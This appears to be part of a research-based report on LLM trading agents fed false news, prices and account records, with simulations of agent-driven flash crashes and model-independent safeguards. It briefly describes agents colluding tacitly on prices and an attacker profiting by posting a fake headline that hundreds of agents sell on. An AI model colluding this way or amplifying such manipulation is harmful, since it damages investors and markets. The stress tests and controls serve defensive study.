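The adaptive agent traded under three conditions: no news, real news, and fake news about some of the stocks. The fake stories described dramatic crises and breakthroughs, but the share prices were real.

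| Adaptive agent | Return | Largest drawdown | Largest holding, average share of the account | Largest holding, peak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 26% | 39% |
| With real news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 43% | 80% |
| With fake news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 41% | 77% |

The agent earned $263 with fake news, compared with $580 with real news, and its drawdown was only slightly larger. Most of the additional risk came from having news at all, because the agent put much more money into a single stock whether the stories were true or false. An agent that concentrates its money this way can lose more when a story is false.

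The procedural agent returned 5.83% with fake news, and its largest holding averaged only 13% of the account. Yan and colleagues describe this return as close to the agent's return without fake news. However, the procedural agent returned only 0.91% and 0.99% in the accurate-data runs they report for their other tests. The fixed stages kept the portfolio diversified, but the results don't show how much fake news cost this agent, if anything.

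### False prices and false account records

In another test, the adaptive agent received false prices for Microsoft and Apple. On the first day, Microsoft appeared to have fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The agent treated this as a bargain and bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares for $1,900, leaving $739 in cash. The next day, the prices it received were back at $520.54 and $258.45. The agent sold everything and calculated a gain of about $3,029.

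Nobody could have made that profit in a real market. If Microsoft was actually trading above $500, a limit order to buy at $200 would not have filled, and a market order would have cost more than twice what the agent expected.

On the third day, the agent's log listed the nine Apple shares, worth $2,336, as still in the account, although the agent had sold them the day before. It decided to wait. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination. But they also describe that day's input as including an account reconciliation indicating that some shares were still there, so the agent may have repeated a false record instead of inventing one.

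Yan and colleagues also falsified the account records in two tests. In one, they added trades that had never taken place to the agent's saved history. In the other, they gave the agent a false number for its current holding of a stock, while a separate log kept the true one.

| Agent and records | Return | Largest drawdown | Largest holding, average share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, accurate records | 7.81% | 2.33% | 26% |
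| Adaptive, false past trades | 1.88% | 3.41% | 21% |
| Adaptive, false current holding | 9.83% | 3.12% | 44% |
| Procedural, accurate records | 0.91–0.99% | 1.5–1.6% | 12–13% |
| Procedural, false past trades | −0.17% | 1.74% | 12% |
| Procedural, false current holding | −61.02% | 91.97% | 98% |

The false figure for the current holding had opposite effects on the two agents. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero, so it kept buying the same stock. The stock rose that month and the agent earned more than it did with accurate records, but it was taking a risk that nobody had chosen and that the return did not show.

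The procedural agent's data always showed a positive holding, so it kept selling to reduce it. It soon ran out of shares and began selling short, which means selling borrowed shares that it would have to buy back later. Short sellers lose money when the price rises, and the market was rising. The account fell from $5,000 to about $1,929. On average, the agent's positions were worth almost six and a half times the account's value.

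A real broker would normally have demanded more money or closed the positions long before that point. Some brokers would not have allowed short sales at all. Robinhood, for example, did not let the first agents connected to it sell short.

These results come from one month in which the market rose, and they leave out fees and the difference between expected and actual trade prices. Yan and colleagues give one result for each condition and no number of repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the returns would vary by chance. The agent with real news had a volatility of 30%. If that is an annual figure, as it appears to be, its monthly return would typically vary by almost 9 percentage points. The returns with real and fake news differed by only 6.3 points. Both runs took place in the same market, which removes some of this variation, but the gap could still be partly luck. The 61% loss is much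 less likely to be luck, because the false holding led directly to the repeated sales.

### One headline and three models

As part of their review, FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena tested single decisions instead of a month of trading. They asked three models what to do with a holding of 300 shares. Each model saw the recent prices, the position and its profit or loss. In half of the cases, it also saw one unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. The model had to answer with a single order to buy, sell or hold.

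Each model made 324 decisions. When the report was present, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 100%. They almost always sold the whole position. In some of these cases, the share price had risen 6% in the last five minutes, which a trader would not expect after such news, but DeepSeek and Gemini sold anyway.

Luna never traded without the headline, so the headline caused all of its sales. The other two models also responded to prices. Without the headline, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall.

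Other stories had much the same effect. Wang and Saxena told Luna and DeepSeek that the company had lowered its forecast or that its chief executive had resigned. They also tried a prompt modeled on multi-role designs, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged caution. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of story and prompt, and Luna in at least 20. With the multi-role prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 cases. The risk manager's advice may even encourage a sale, since selling looks like the cautious choice.

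Selling on such a report isn't always a mistake, because if the SEC is investigating, a trader who waits for confirmation may have to sell at a much lower price. No version of the main test included confirmation from a reliable source, so it doesn't show whether the models would have treated confirmed news differently.

### Four hoaxes that moved real markets

Wang and Saxena also replayed four historical hoaxes, each with its original type of source. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex went out through a wire service, and the company lost $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. In 2013, the hacked Associated Press account falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The market lost $136 billion within minutes, which Wang and Saxena attribute to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. In 2022, an account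 impersonating the drug maker Eli Lilly announced free insulin. In 2023, a false report described an explosion at the Pentagon.

The table shows how often each model sold its shares.

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, with Obama's name removed | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |
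| Pentagon report | Almost never | 99% | 90% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, possibly because the release looked like the company's own announcement and so seemed to need no confirmation.

The Associated Press tweet also shows how memory can distort such a test. When the tweet contained Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. In 98 of the other 116 replies, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. With the name included, it had apparently recognized a famous event from its training text instead of judging whether the report was credible. Testing an agent on the exact wording of well-known hoaxes can therefore make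 it look more skeptical than it would be about a new hoax.

A single agent that acts on a false headline may lose very little. If it sells 300 shares at $50 and the price doesn't move, it can buy them back for the same amount plus fees. But if other traders also act on the headline, the agent may sell at $47 and miss the recovery to $50, which would leave the customer $900 worse off than if she had held. The loss depends on how many others make the same mistake. Wang and Saxena went on to simulate a market with hundreds of such agents.

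### From false inputs to invented figures

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the false data, so the results show what an agent does with a false belief. They don't show how often a model would have invented one. The average cost of invented figures depends on both:

Average cost per trade = share of trades based on an invented figure × average loss on those trades

If one trade in 200 were based on an invented figure and each of those trades lost $2,381, the average cost would be about $12 per trade. The tests provide some evidence about the size of the loss. How often an agent trades on an invented figure depends on its model, tools and instructions, and nobody has published a measurement of that rate for live trading accounts.

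A figure that a model invents probably has similar consequences to a false input, because later steps may treat the two alike. But the fake stories in *TradeTrap* were dramatic, whereas a model that fills an empty field usually writes something plausible. Reporting earnings of $2.60 instead of $2.00 would probably cause a less extreme reaction than news of a crisis, but the error would also be harder to notice.

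### Documented losses

No well-documented public case shows an investor losing money on a stock trade because an LLM invented a figure. False inputs caused losses in the Emulex and Associated Press hoaxes, but both hoaxes predate LLM agents. The closest recent cases involve cryptocurrency.

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes the largest of these losses. In February 2026 he gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000. Strangers created a crypto token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. A few days later, a software error forced him to restart the agent's session, and the agent lost its record of receiving those tokens. It then bought about $300 worth of the same token to give to someone who had asked for money. When it checked its balance afterward, it saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent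 the person the entire amount.

The balance was correct and up to date, so a search for made-up or stale numbers would have found nothing wrong. The agent was mistaken about where the tokens had come from. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed the mistake, and so would checking the gift's value, which was about 1,500 times what the agent had meant to give.

The size of the loss is uncertain. pashpashpash puts it at roughly $450,000, but Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives about $250,000. If selling 5% of all tokens at once would push the price down, the holding was worth less than its market price. Strangers had given the agent the tokens, and attention to the mistake brought in enough trading fees that the wallet later held over $300,000.

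A smaller case fits the definition of a false input more closely. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a crypto wallet agent that exchanged 200 USDT, a token designed to be worth one dollar, for another asset. The transaction went through, but a faulty status check led the agent to report that it had failed. A retry then exchanged another 200 USDT. The second payment also bought the asset, so the user lost less than $200, but she ended up with twice the position she wanted. Yin built the system, whose record covers 108 live operations.

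*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of crypto trading agents before customers put real money into them. In these tests, 57% of sell decisions cited trading rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law, told the agents that past decisions were not precedents, and banned invented rules. The agents also placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours when one token's price crashed, because they did not account for the compensation that holders would receive. Barton and colleagues do not say how much money either mistake would have cost.

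Customers then funded 3,505 of these agents with real cryptocurrency for 21 days. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median account ended with about half its starting value, and only 16.2% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, and the tokens were highly speculative, so an agent could lose money without acting on false data.

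The same study followed a second group of agents, most of which traded with simulated money. They typically used five times leverage regardless of market volatility, so their positions were worth five times the money committed to them. At that level, the $2,381 loss on the invented earnings would become $11,905. Barton and colleagues link the agents' losses mainly to position sizes, the customers' settings and poorly timed exits.

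One result suggests that a false figure might change what an agent buys but not how much. The agent was instructed to state how far the price could move before the platform forcibly closed the position, and it did so correctly in 45% of its decisions to open one. Stating this distance made no difference to the size of the trade, which depended largely on the customer's risk setting. A false figure might have just as little effect on size in a similar system.

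AI models have also lost money in public trading contests where invented figures had no known role. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes four contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks, each starting every contest with $10,000. Together they lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The organizer blamed bad timing, wrong position sizes and too much trading. Bloomberg also reports that large financial firms generally keep a person involved when real money is at stake, which gives their agents fewer chances to cause such losses on their own.

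An invented figure could still have contributed to some of these losses. A record of prices and orders shows that a trade lost money, but finding an invented figure requires comparing the agent's reasons with the data it received. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) did this on a small scale, with 52 decisions in each of three set-ups. An automatic score marked claims that the agent's data could not justify. One model had 18 high-scoring decisions, and another had three.

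A separate risk layer could change or block the agents' orders. It intervened in 83% of the first model's high-scoring decisions and 91% of its other decisions. Because it intervened in most decisions in both groups, it wasn't singling out the unsupported ones. It may still have stopped many of them before they could cause trouble, as the study suggests.

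## What happens when many agents believe the same falsehood

When several hundred agents sell the same stock on a false report within a few minutes, each sale lowers the price the next seller gets. The falling price also hurts investors who never saw the report.

### Why agents make the same mistake together

Human investors copy one another, but agents have extra reasons to be wrong at the same time. Many of them run on the same few models. 14 of the 15 designs in Wang and Saxena's review take news as an input, so one false story can reach nearly all of them. Builders also copy the same published designs, and the most popular has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

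Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Wang and Saxena cite research in which the stock-price predictions of eight LLMs moved together, and another study in which ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this is:

Number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If ten forecasters are worth 1.4 independent ones, r is about 0.68. At that correlation, a hundred forecasters would be worth only about 1.5, because most of their errors would point the same way instead of canceling out.

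Agreement among agents does no harm when they are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with LLM traders, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the stock's fair value as LLM traders replaced the random ones, because the LLM traders detected pricing errors and traded against them. According to Wang and Saxena, the same research found that LLM traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced the stock together, and that more capable models acted more alike. Better models could therefore make prices more accurate on most days but make shared errors larger when they occur.

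### Shared mistakes and collusion

A shared mistake differs from collusion, in which traders coordinate to profit at the expense of others. Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Suppose two agents quote prices at which they will buy and sell a stock. Each learns that the other soon matches any better price it offers, so neither improves its prices and both earn more on each trade. Agents that all sell on a false headline have not coordinated, and their own customers bear the loss.

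There is some evidence of such collusion, mainly from algorithms that learn by trial and error over many rounds. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which pricing and trading algorithms settled on an outcome that benefited all of them. Xia and colleagues describe collusion among LLM traders only as a plausible risk.

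Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading agents might collude without being detected, or might amplify shocks that began elsewhere (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). He repeated both warnings in November 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A ban on collusion would not prevent shared mistakes, because agents can make them without any contact with one another.

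### A simulated market with hundreds of agents

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to find out how many agents it takes to turn a shared mistake into a crash. The market trades one stock, whose true value stays at $100, for one hour. Each second, the price changes as follows:

Price change = price impact × net orders + noise

Net orders are the shares that traders buy minus those they sell. Price impact, the amount each share of net orders moves the price, starts at $0.0004, so a net sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise fivefold when the price becomes volatile, because buyers and sellers may then withdraw, as they did in the crash of 2010. The noise in the price is typically about one cent.

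Value traders, who know that the stock is worth $100, pull the price back by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it falls below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares for one retail investor and decides every 240 seconds, at a different moment from the others. It buys or sells with the probabilities from Wang and Saxena's tests of single decisions.

A short calculation shows what to expect if 400 agents all sell within one 240-second cycle:

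400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500 shares per second

Value traders buy 500 shares a second only when the price is 500 ÷ 80 = $6.25 below the true value. The price should therefore settle near $93.75, then recover once the agents run out of shares.

The same calculation works well for a large trader who sells at a steady pace. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes should lower the price by $2.50, and in the simulation it fell by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower it by $9.17, and it fell by 9.2%. With 400 agents, however, the average lowest point was about 9.6% below the true value, well beyond $6.25. This is probably because each agent sells 300 shares at once. When several orders arrive close together and price impact has already risen, the price drops sharply before the value traders can buy enough.

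### How many agents a crash takes

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the true value within the hour, and a severe one as a fall to at least 10% below. For comparison, the market fell about 9% in the flash crash of 2010.

In the first experiment, an attacker posts the fake report of an SEC investigation ten minutes into the hour. In the second, a large seller causes a crash like the one in 2010, without any false report. The table shows the results with agents that decide as DeepSeek V4 Flash did.

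| Number of agents | Runs in which the fake headline caused a flash crash | Average depth of the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 30% with 150. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed with each of the three models. The 300 agents held 90,000 shares in total, while the steady seller sold 120,000 and the price fell only 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because they sold within about four minutes instead of ten, and each sold its whole position at once.

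In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, fell to about $91, and recovered within minutes. The recovery came too late for most of the investors, because in runs like this the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below the true value. The average investor lost 5.2% compared with holding the shares, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 position. An attacker who had sold the stock short before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any of the agents.

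The choice of model mattered more with the historical hoaxes. The fake Emulex press release crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents of any of the three models. The Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes crashed it in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect with Luna agents, which nearly always held their shares.

In the second experiment, the agents reacted to a real fall in the price. DeepSeek agents often sold once the price had dropped and their positions were losing money, which lowered the price further and prompted other agents to sell. With 400 DeepSeek agents, investors ended up 6.9% behind someone who had held. With 300, even the 2.6% fall caused by the steady seller became a flash crash in 94% of runs. Luna agents did not deepen either fall, because they never traded on price changes alone.

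The result for Gemini is less certain. With 800 Gemini agents, the steady seller caused a flash crash in 92% of runs, but the agents' behavior in each market state came from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs with a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. When they did the same check for 400 DeepSeek agents, the depth of the 2010-sized crash ranged only from 15.8% to 18.1%.

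### Halts, loss limits and a second source

Wang and Saxena then tested three controls. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for an LLM. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost more than 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

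| | Fake headline | Steady seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration completely stopped the effect of the fake headline, but it didn't help when the agents were reacting to real prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs, which fits the earlier result that 200 agents are usually enough to cause a crash.

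With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The halt worked against all three shocks, but it also interrupted normal trading. In a quiet hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

The outcome depended heavily on what the loss limit does when an agent reaches it. Many investors use a stop-loss, which sells the position at a set loss. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past a 3% loss, and their sales pushed still more past it. Xia and colleagues had described this kind of simultaneous exit as a risk of similar strategies. A limit that only stops the agent from trading leaves the investor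 with the shares but adds no sales to the fall.

With the halt and hard limits, the price still adjusted when bad news was true, which eases the worry that a halt would trap investors. In a test where the stock's value dropped by 8%, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value under these controls. Without them, agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 points behind those who held.

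US exchanges have an automatic pause for large stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulation, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the past five minutes and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause never started in the 300 headline runs. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average and the limit fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%. In the 2010-sized crash, the pause started about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

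### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated agents are alike in ways that real ones may not be, and Wang and Saxena varied several of these assumptions.

Agents crash the market much more easily when each sells everything in one order. With 200 agents, the market crashed in about 90% of headline runs when each agent used one order, 13% to 17% when each split its sale into two, and none when each used four. But with 400 agents or more, the market crashed in every run, however the agents split their sales.

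The timing of decisions matters more. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. Giving the agents five investor personalities, such as a day trader and a cautious retiree, cut the crash rate for 200 agents to 4%, but 400 agents still crashed the market in every run. The personalities also led some Luna agents to become momentum traders, who sell when prices fall, and 400 Luna agents then turned the small price fall caused by the steady seller into a flash crash in every run.

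The strength of the value traders is also an assumption. Doubling the number of value traders prevented every headline crash with 200 agents, but none with 400. The number of agents needed to cause a crash grows roughly in line with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run.

Other assumptions were not tested. The simulated value traders always know the stock's true value, but real ones might believe the hoax too and stop buying, which would deepen the fall. Large firms might buy an obvious bargain much faster than the simulated traders do. The simulation has only one stock, so it can't show whether selling would spread to other companies, or whether calm prices elsewhere would reassure traders that the report was false.

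Wang and Saxena also replaced the measured probabilities with live decisions by GPT-5.6 Luna, which received prices that its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, and with 400 it crashed in all five runs, the same as before. Using measured probabilities instead of live decisions therefore probably didn't cause the crashes.

### Simulations in which LLM agents stayed calm

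LLM investors look safer in other experiments. Anand and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund, in an article the European Central Bank published in May 2026 without endorsing its views. If too many leave, the fund can fail, so each investor has to consider both the fund's investments and what the others will do.

One study compared LLMs with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the value of each action from past results. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive if everyone left. The LLM investors never withdrew when the fund was that strong. During training, the Q-learning investors had sometimes earned nothing by staying but had always earned a little by leaving, so they learned to leave and stopped finding out whether staying had become safe.

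When the fund was neither strong nor weak, each agent's best choice was to stay or withdraw along with the others. Identical LLMs with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do, so their withdrawals were hard to predict. Their decisions became more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund. Giving agents different data therefore does not guarantee that they will act differently.

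*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports somewhat similar results. In its experimental markets, LLM traders varied less than people, relied more on what the asset was worth, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do.

These results are compatible with the simulated headline crash because the agents in the two studies had different information. Anand and colleagues told their investors about the fund's real condition. Wang and Saxena's agents saw a false report and recent prices, but nobody told them that the stock was still worth $100, so the company's strength could not reassure them.

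### What the Bank of England has warned about

The Bank of England has given this problem more attention as agents have spread. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was simulating herding that could amplify a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

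In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in a speech, *Agents of change*, that agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could make a stressed market more volatile (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She acknowledged that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

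In November the Financial Policy Committee repeated the warning and extended it to bank deposits, which agents could move quickly between banks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee also thought that firms had so far made limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial services, so the share of firms that let agents trade freely could be lower.

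### Whether there are enough agents to matter yet

Agents are probably still too few, too slow and too varied to crash a large stock. Wang and Saxena note that the 1,500 agents in their deeper market equal about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood holds roughly $1,700. Together, the simulated agents hold $45 million, equivalent to about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts, and it is unlikely that so much of that money would be invested in a single company.

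A thinly traded stock is a more realistic target. In the basic simulation, 300 agents with a total of $9 million were enough to crash the market every time. That sum is less than 4% of the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts. Many agents could plausibly buy shares in the same small company if they used the same service to find stocks gaining popularity on social media.

Deciding slowly offers some protection when agents react to falling prices. The DeepSeek agents deepened the 2010-sized crash to 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds, and to 35.9% when they decided every 60. Faster models would therefore weaken this protection. Deciding slowly offers little protection against a false headline, which crashed the market even with the slower agents.

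Differences in timing protect the market better, but they may not last. If many customers used Robinhood's planned Loops feature to have their agents check the news when the market opens, the agents would read the same false story and send their orders within the same few minutes. The BIS, an organization owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), which simulates LLM portfolio managers to study what makes them act alike. The project also compares them with simpler rule-based traders, which would help show how much of the herding comes from the LLMs.

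## Limits and checks that do not depend on the model

In the simulated market, halts and limits outside the LLM kept the agents from causing crashes. Similar controls can protect a single account. A bank or broker can place ordinary software between an agent and its proposed action, and that software can reject the action regardless of what the model has written.

### One order, seven checks

In the earlier example, an agent may buy 200 shares only if quarterly earnings exceed $1.20 per share. The company earned $1.04, but the data service returns an empty field, the model writes $1.31, and the agent proposes to buy at $50. Before the order reaches the market, the broker's software runs a series of checks on it.

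| Check | False data it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Every number has a source and a time | Fabricated and stale figures | False inputs, and real figures for the wrong period or company |
| Ordinary code repeats the calculation | The model's arithmetic mistakes | Errors in the numbers the code starts from |
| Missing data stops the order | Figures the model would invent to fill a gap | Incomplete data that looks complete |
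| A second, independent source confirms important facts | False inputs and most fabricated figures | An error that both sources copied |
| Permissions and position limits | None, but they cap the loss | Any order within the limits |
| A log records the action | None, but it helps to find other orders based on the same figure | The order itself |
| A kill switch stops the agent | None, but it prevents further orders | Orders that have already filled |

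For the source check, the software itself saves every tool reply as it arrives, because a model can make up a tool's reply as easily as a number. The agent must name the saved reply that each number in its proposal came from, and the software looks for the number there. No saved reply contains $1.31, so the software rejects the order.

Each saved figure needs two timestamps, one for when the reply arrived and one for the date the figure refers to. If an agent requests a price on Monday morning and gets Friday's close, the price is three days old even though the reply arrived seconds ago. The broker can set a different age limit for each kind of figure, such as five seconds for a share price and one quarter for earnings.

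Next, code repeats the calculation using the saved figures instead of the model's text. In this case, it only has to test whether earnings exceed $1.20. A person should approve the formula in advance, because if the agent chooses it, the code may correctly apply the wrong formula.

The empty earnings field should also stop the order. Code can require a number in that field, and it can compare the number of rows in a table with the number in the database. It can also stop any order based on a price far below the previous close. That rule would have prevented the purchases of Microsoft and Apple at false prices in *TradeTrap*, although it would also stop an agent from trading during a real crash. An instruction to the model is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the model detects the problem.

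The software needs a second source only for facts the trade depends on. If the data vendor had listed the earnings as $1.40, the figure would have passed every earlier check, but the company's filing would have shown a different number.

News is harder to confirm. Wang and Saxena advise builders to record where each item came from and when, to prefer official data to social media, and to show a person any unusual claim that has only one source. Checking only for a trusted label would probably have let through all four hoaxes they replayed, so the second source has to confirm the event itself.

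Permissions and limits work even if every figure the agent receives is false. The agent's login might let it trade shares in one account but not withdraw money. Wang and Saxena suggest, for example, capping each new position at 2% of the portfolio. In a $100,000 account, the agent could buy 40 shares at $50 instead of 200, and a fall to $46 would cost $160 instead of $800.

The limit has to use the broker's record of prices and holdings. A limit that relied on the false holding in *TradeTrap* would have allowed the sales that led to the 61% loss. The limit also has to count orders that haven't filled yet, or an agent could send ten orders that each fit within it but together exceed it.

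If the vendor corrects its earnings figure a week later, the broker can search the log for every order that relied on the wrong figure. The log therefore has to include the figures, the results of the checks and any human approval, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

A kill switch blocks the agent's new orders and cancels any still pending. A person can trigger it, or it can trigger automatically, for example after three rejected orders within a minute. It should not automatically sell the agent's holdings, because such sales made crashes far worse in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

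### The same checks before an account freeze

In Maria Lopez's case, the agent proposes to freeze her account because of a 2019 fraud conviction. The source check finds the article, which contains her name, the crime and the year. A check that only compared words would pass the claim, so the software also has to compare details that identify the person, such as age. The woman in the article is 61 and the customer is 34, so the claim fails.

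If the article gives no age, the software should keep the conviction out of the customer's risk rating until the bank has confirmed it. The bank could settle the question with a court record that gives a date of birth, but not with a second article based on the first.

Missing data calls for a different response in fraud detection than in trading. A trading agent that doesn't buy a stock leaves the account unchanged, but if a bank's agent does nothing, the payment goes out and the bank may never get it back. A temporary hold gives the bank time to check without closing the account. If the agent could hold one payment for up to 24 hours, and only staff could freeze or close an account, Lopez's $1,500 payment to her builder would wait at most a day and she could still pay her rent.

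This fits the advice in American Banker that banks start agents on less consequential, reversible tasks and add safeguards for important decisions. A hold can still do harm, for example if a house purchase fails because the money arrives a day late. The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the case within 24 hours, because a criminal can wait out a hold that ends automatically, while one that renews automatically becomes a freeze that nobody approved.

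Closing an alert needs the same checks. Before the agent can clear the money mule because a furniture shop's owner has the same name, the software should require evidence that the shop belongs to this customer. Otherwise the bank checks for mistakes that hurt honest customers but not for those that help criminals.

Volume limits help because a faulty agent repeats its mistake. If it may place at most 50 holds an hour, a fault that lasts two hours affects at most 100 payments. The bank can then use the log to find every record that relied on the article, including the risk rating and any report to the authorities.

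### What the checks cost

A one-minute check costs little in a calm market. By the formula used earlier for stale prices, a $50 stock that typically moves 1.9% a day moves about 5 cents in a minute, or $10 on 200 shares. If the agent waits an hour for a second source, the typical move is about 37 cents, or $75. The price can move in either direction, so these amounts are not average losses.

Waiting is more expensive when bad news is true. Suppose an agent holds 300 shares and reads an unconfirmed report. If the report is false, selling at once costs $900, as in the earlier example of a sale at $47 before a recovery to $50. If the report is true, waiting for confirmation costs another $1 per share, or $300. With p as the probability that the report is true, the two choices cost the same on average when:

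900 × (1 − p) = 300 × p, so p = 75%

The agent should therefore wait unless the report is more than 75% likely to be true. If waiting would cost $3 per share, the threshold falls to 50%.

The checks and limits also block some good trades. If five checks each wrongly reject 1% of good orders, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 5%. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a tight position limit combined with an automatic halt cut the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. Doubling the position limit largely avoided this drop.

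Two sources can give false confidence if one copies the other. Suppose two data services are each wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.01% of cases. But if the second service copies 30% of its figures from the first, the share is:

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.01% ≈ 0.31%

That is about 30 times as high, and adding a third service that copies from the same place would hardly reduce it. The bank or broker therefore has to find out where each source got its figure, which is another reason to record provenance.

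### What published designs and their code contain

Wang and Saxena looked for these controls in academic trading agents. They started with 127 candidate papers and selected 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail to assess. They then rated each design on nine measures of how it handles market shocks and attacks.

No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for an LLM. TradingAgents, for example, has a risk team that can override a trade, but it acts by exchanging messages with the other agents. According to the detailed results, none of the designs had either provenance or corroboration. Six received partial credit for steps such as voting or debate, which can filter out random errors but may not help if every agent reads the same false report.

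These ratings are based on what the papers describe, so a running system could have a control that its paper omits. The sample is also small compared with the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues surveyed.

Wang and Saxena checked the seven public code releases separately. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine each one three times, and the runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. An LLM's judgment is not strong evidence by itself, and when they had an LLM rate the papers, it disagreed with the human reviewers on 53% of judgments. But they also used ordinary software to search the code for order commands and risk limits, and a separate reading of the code settled the disagreements between runs.

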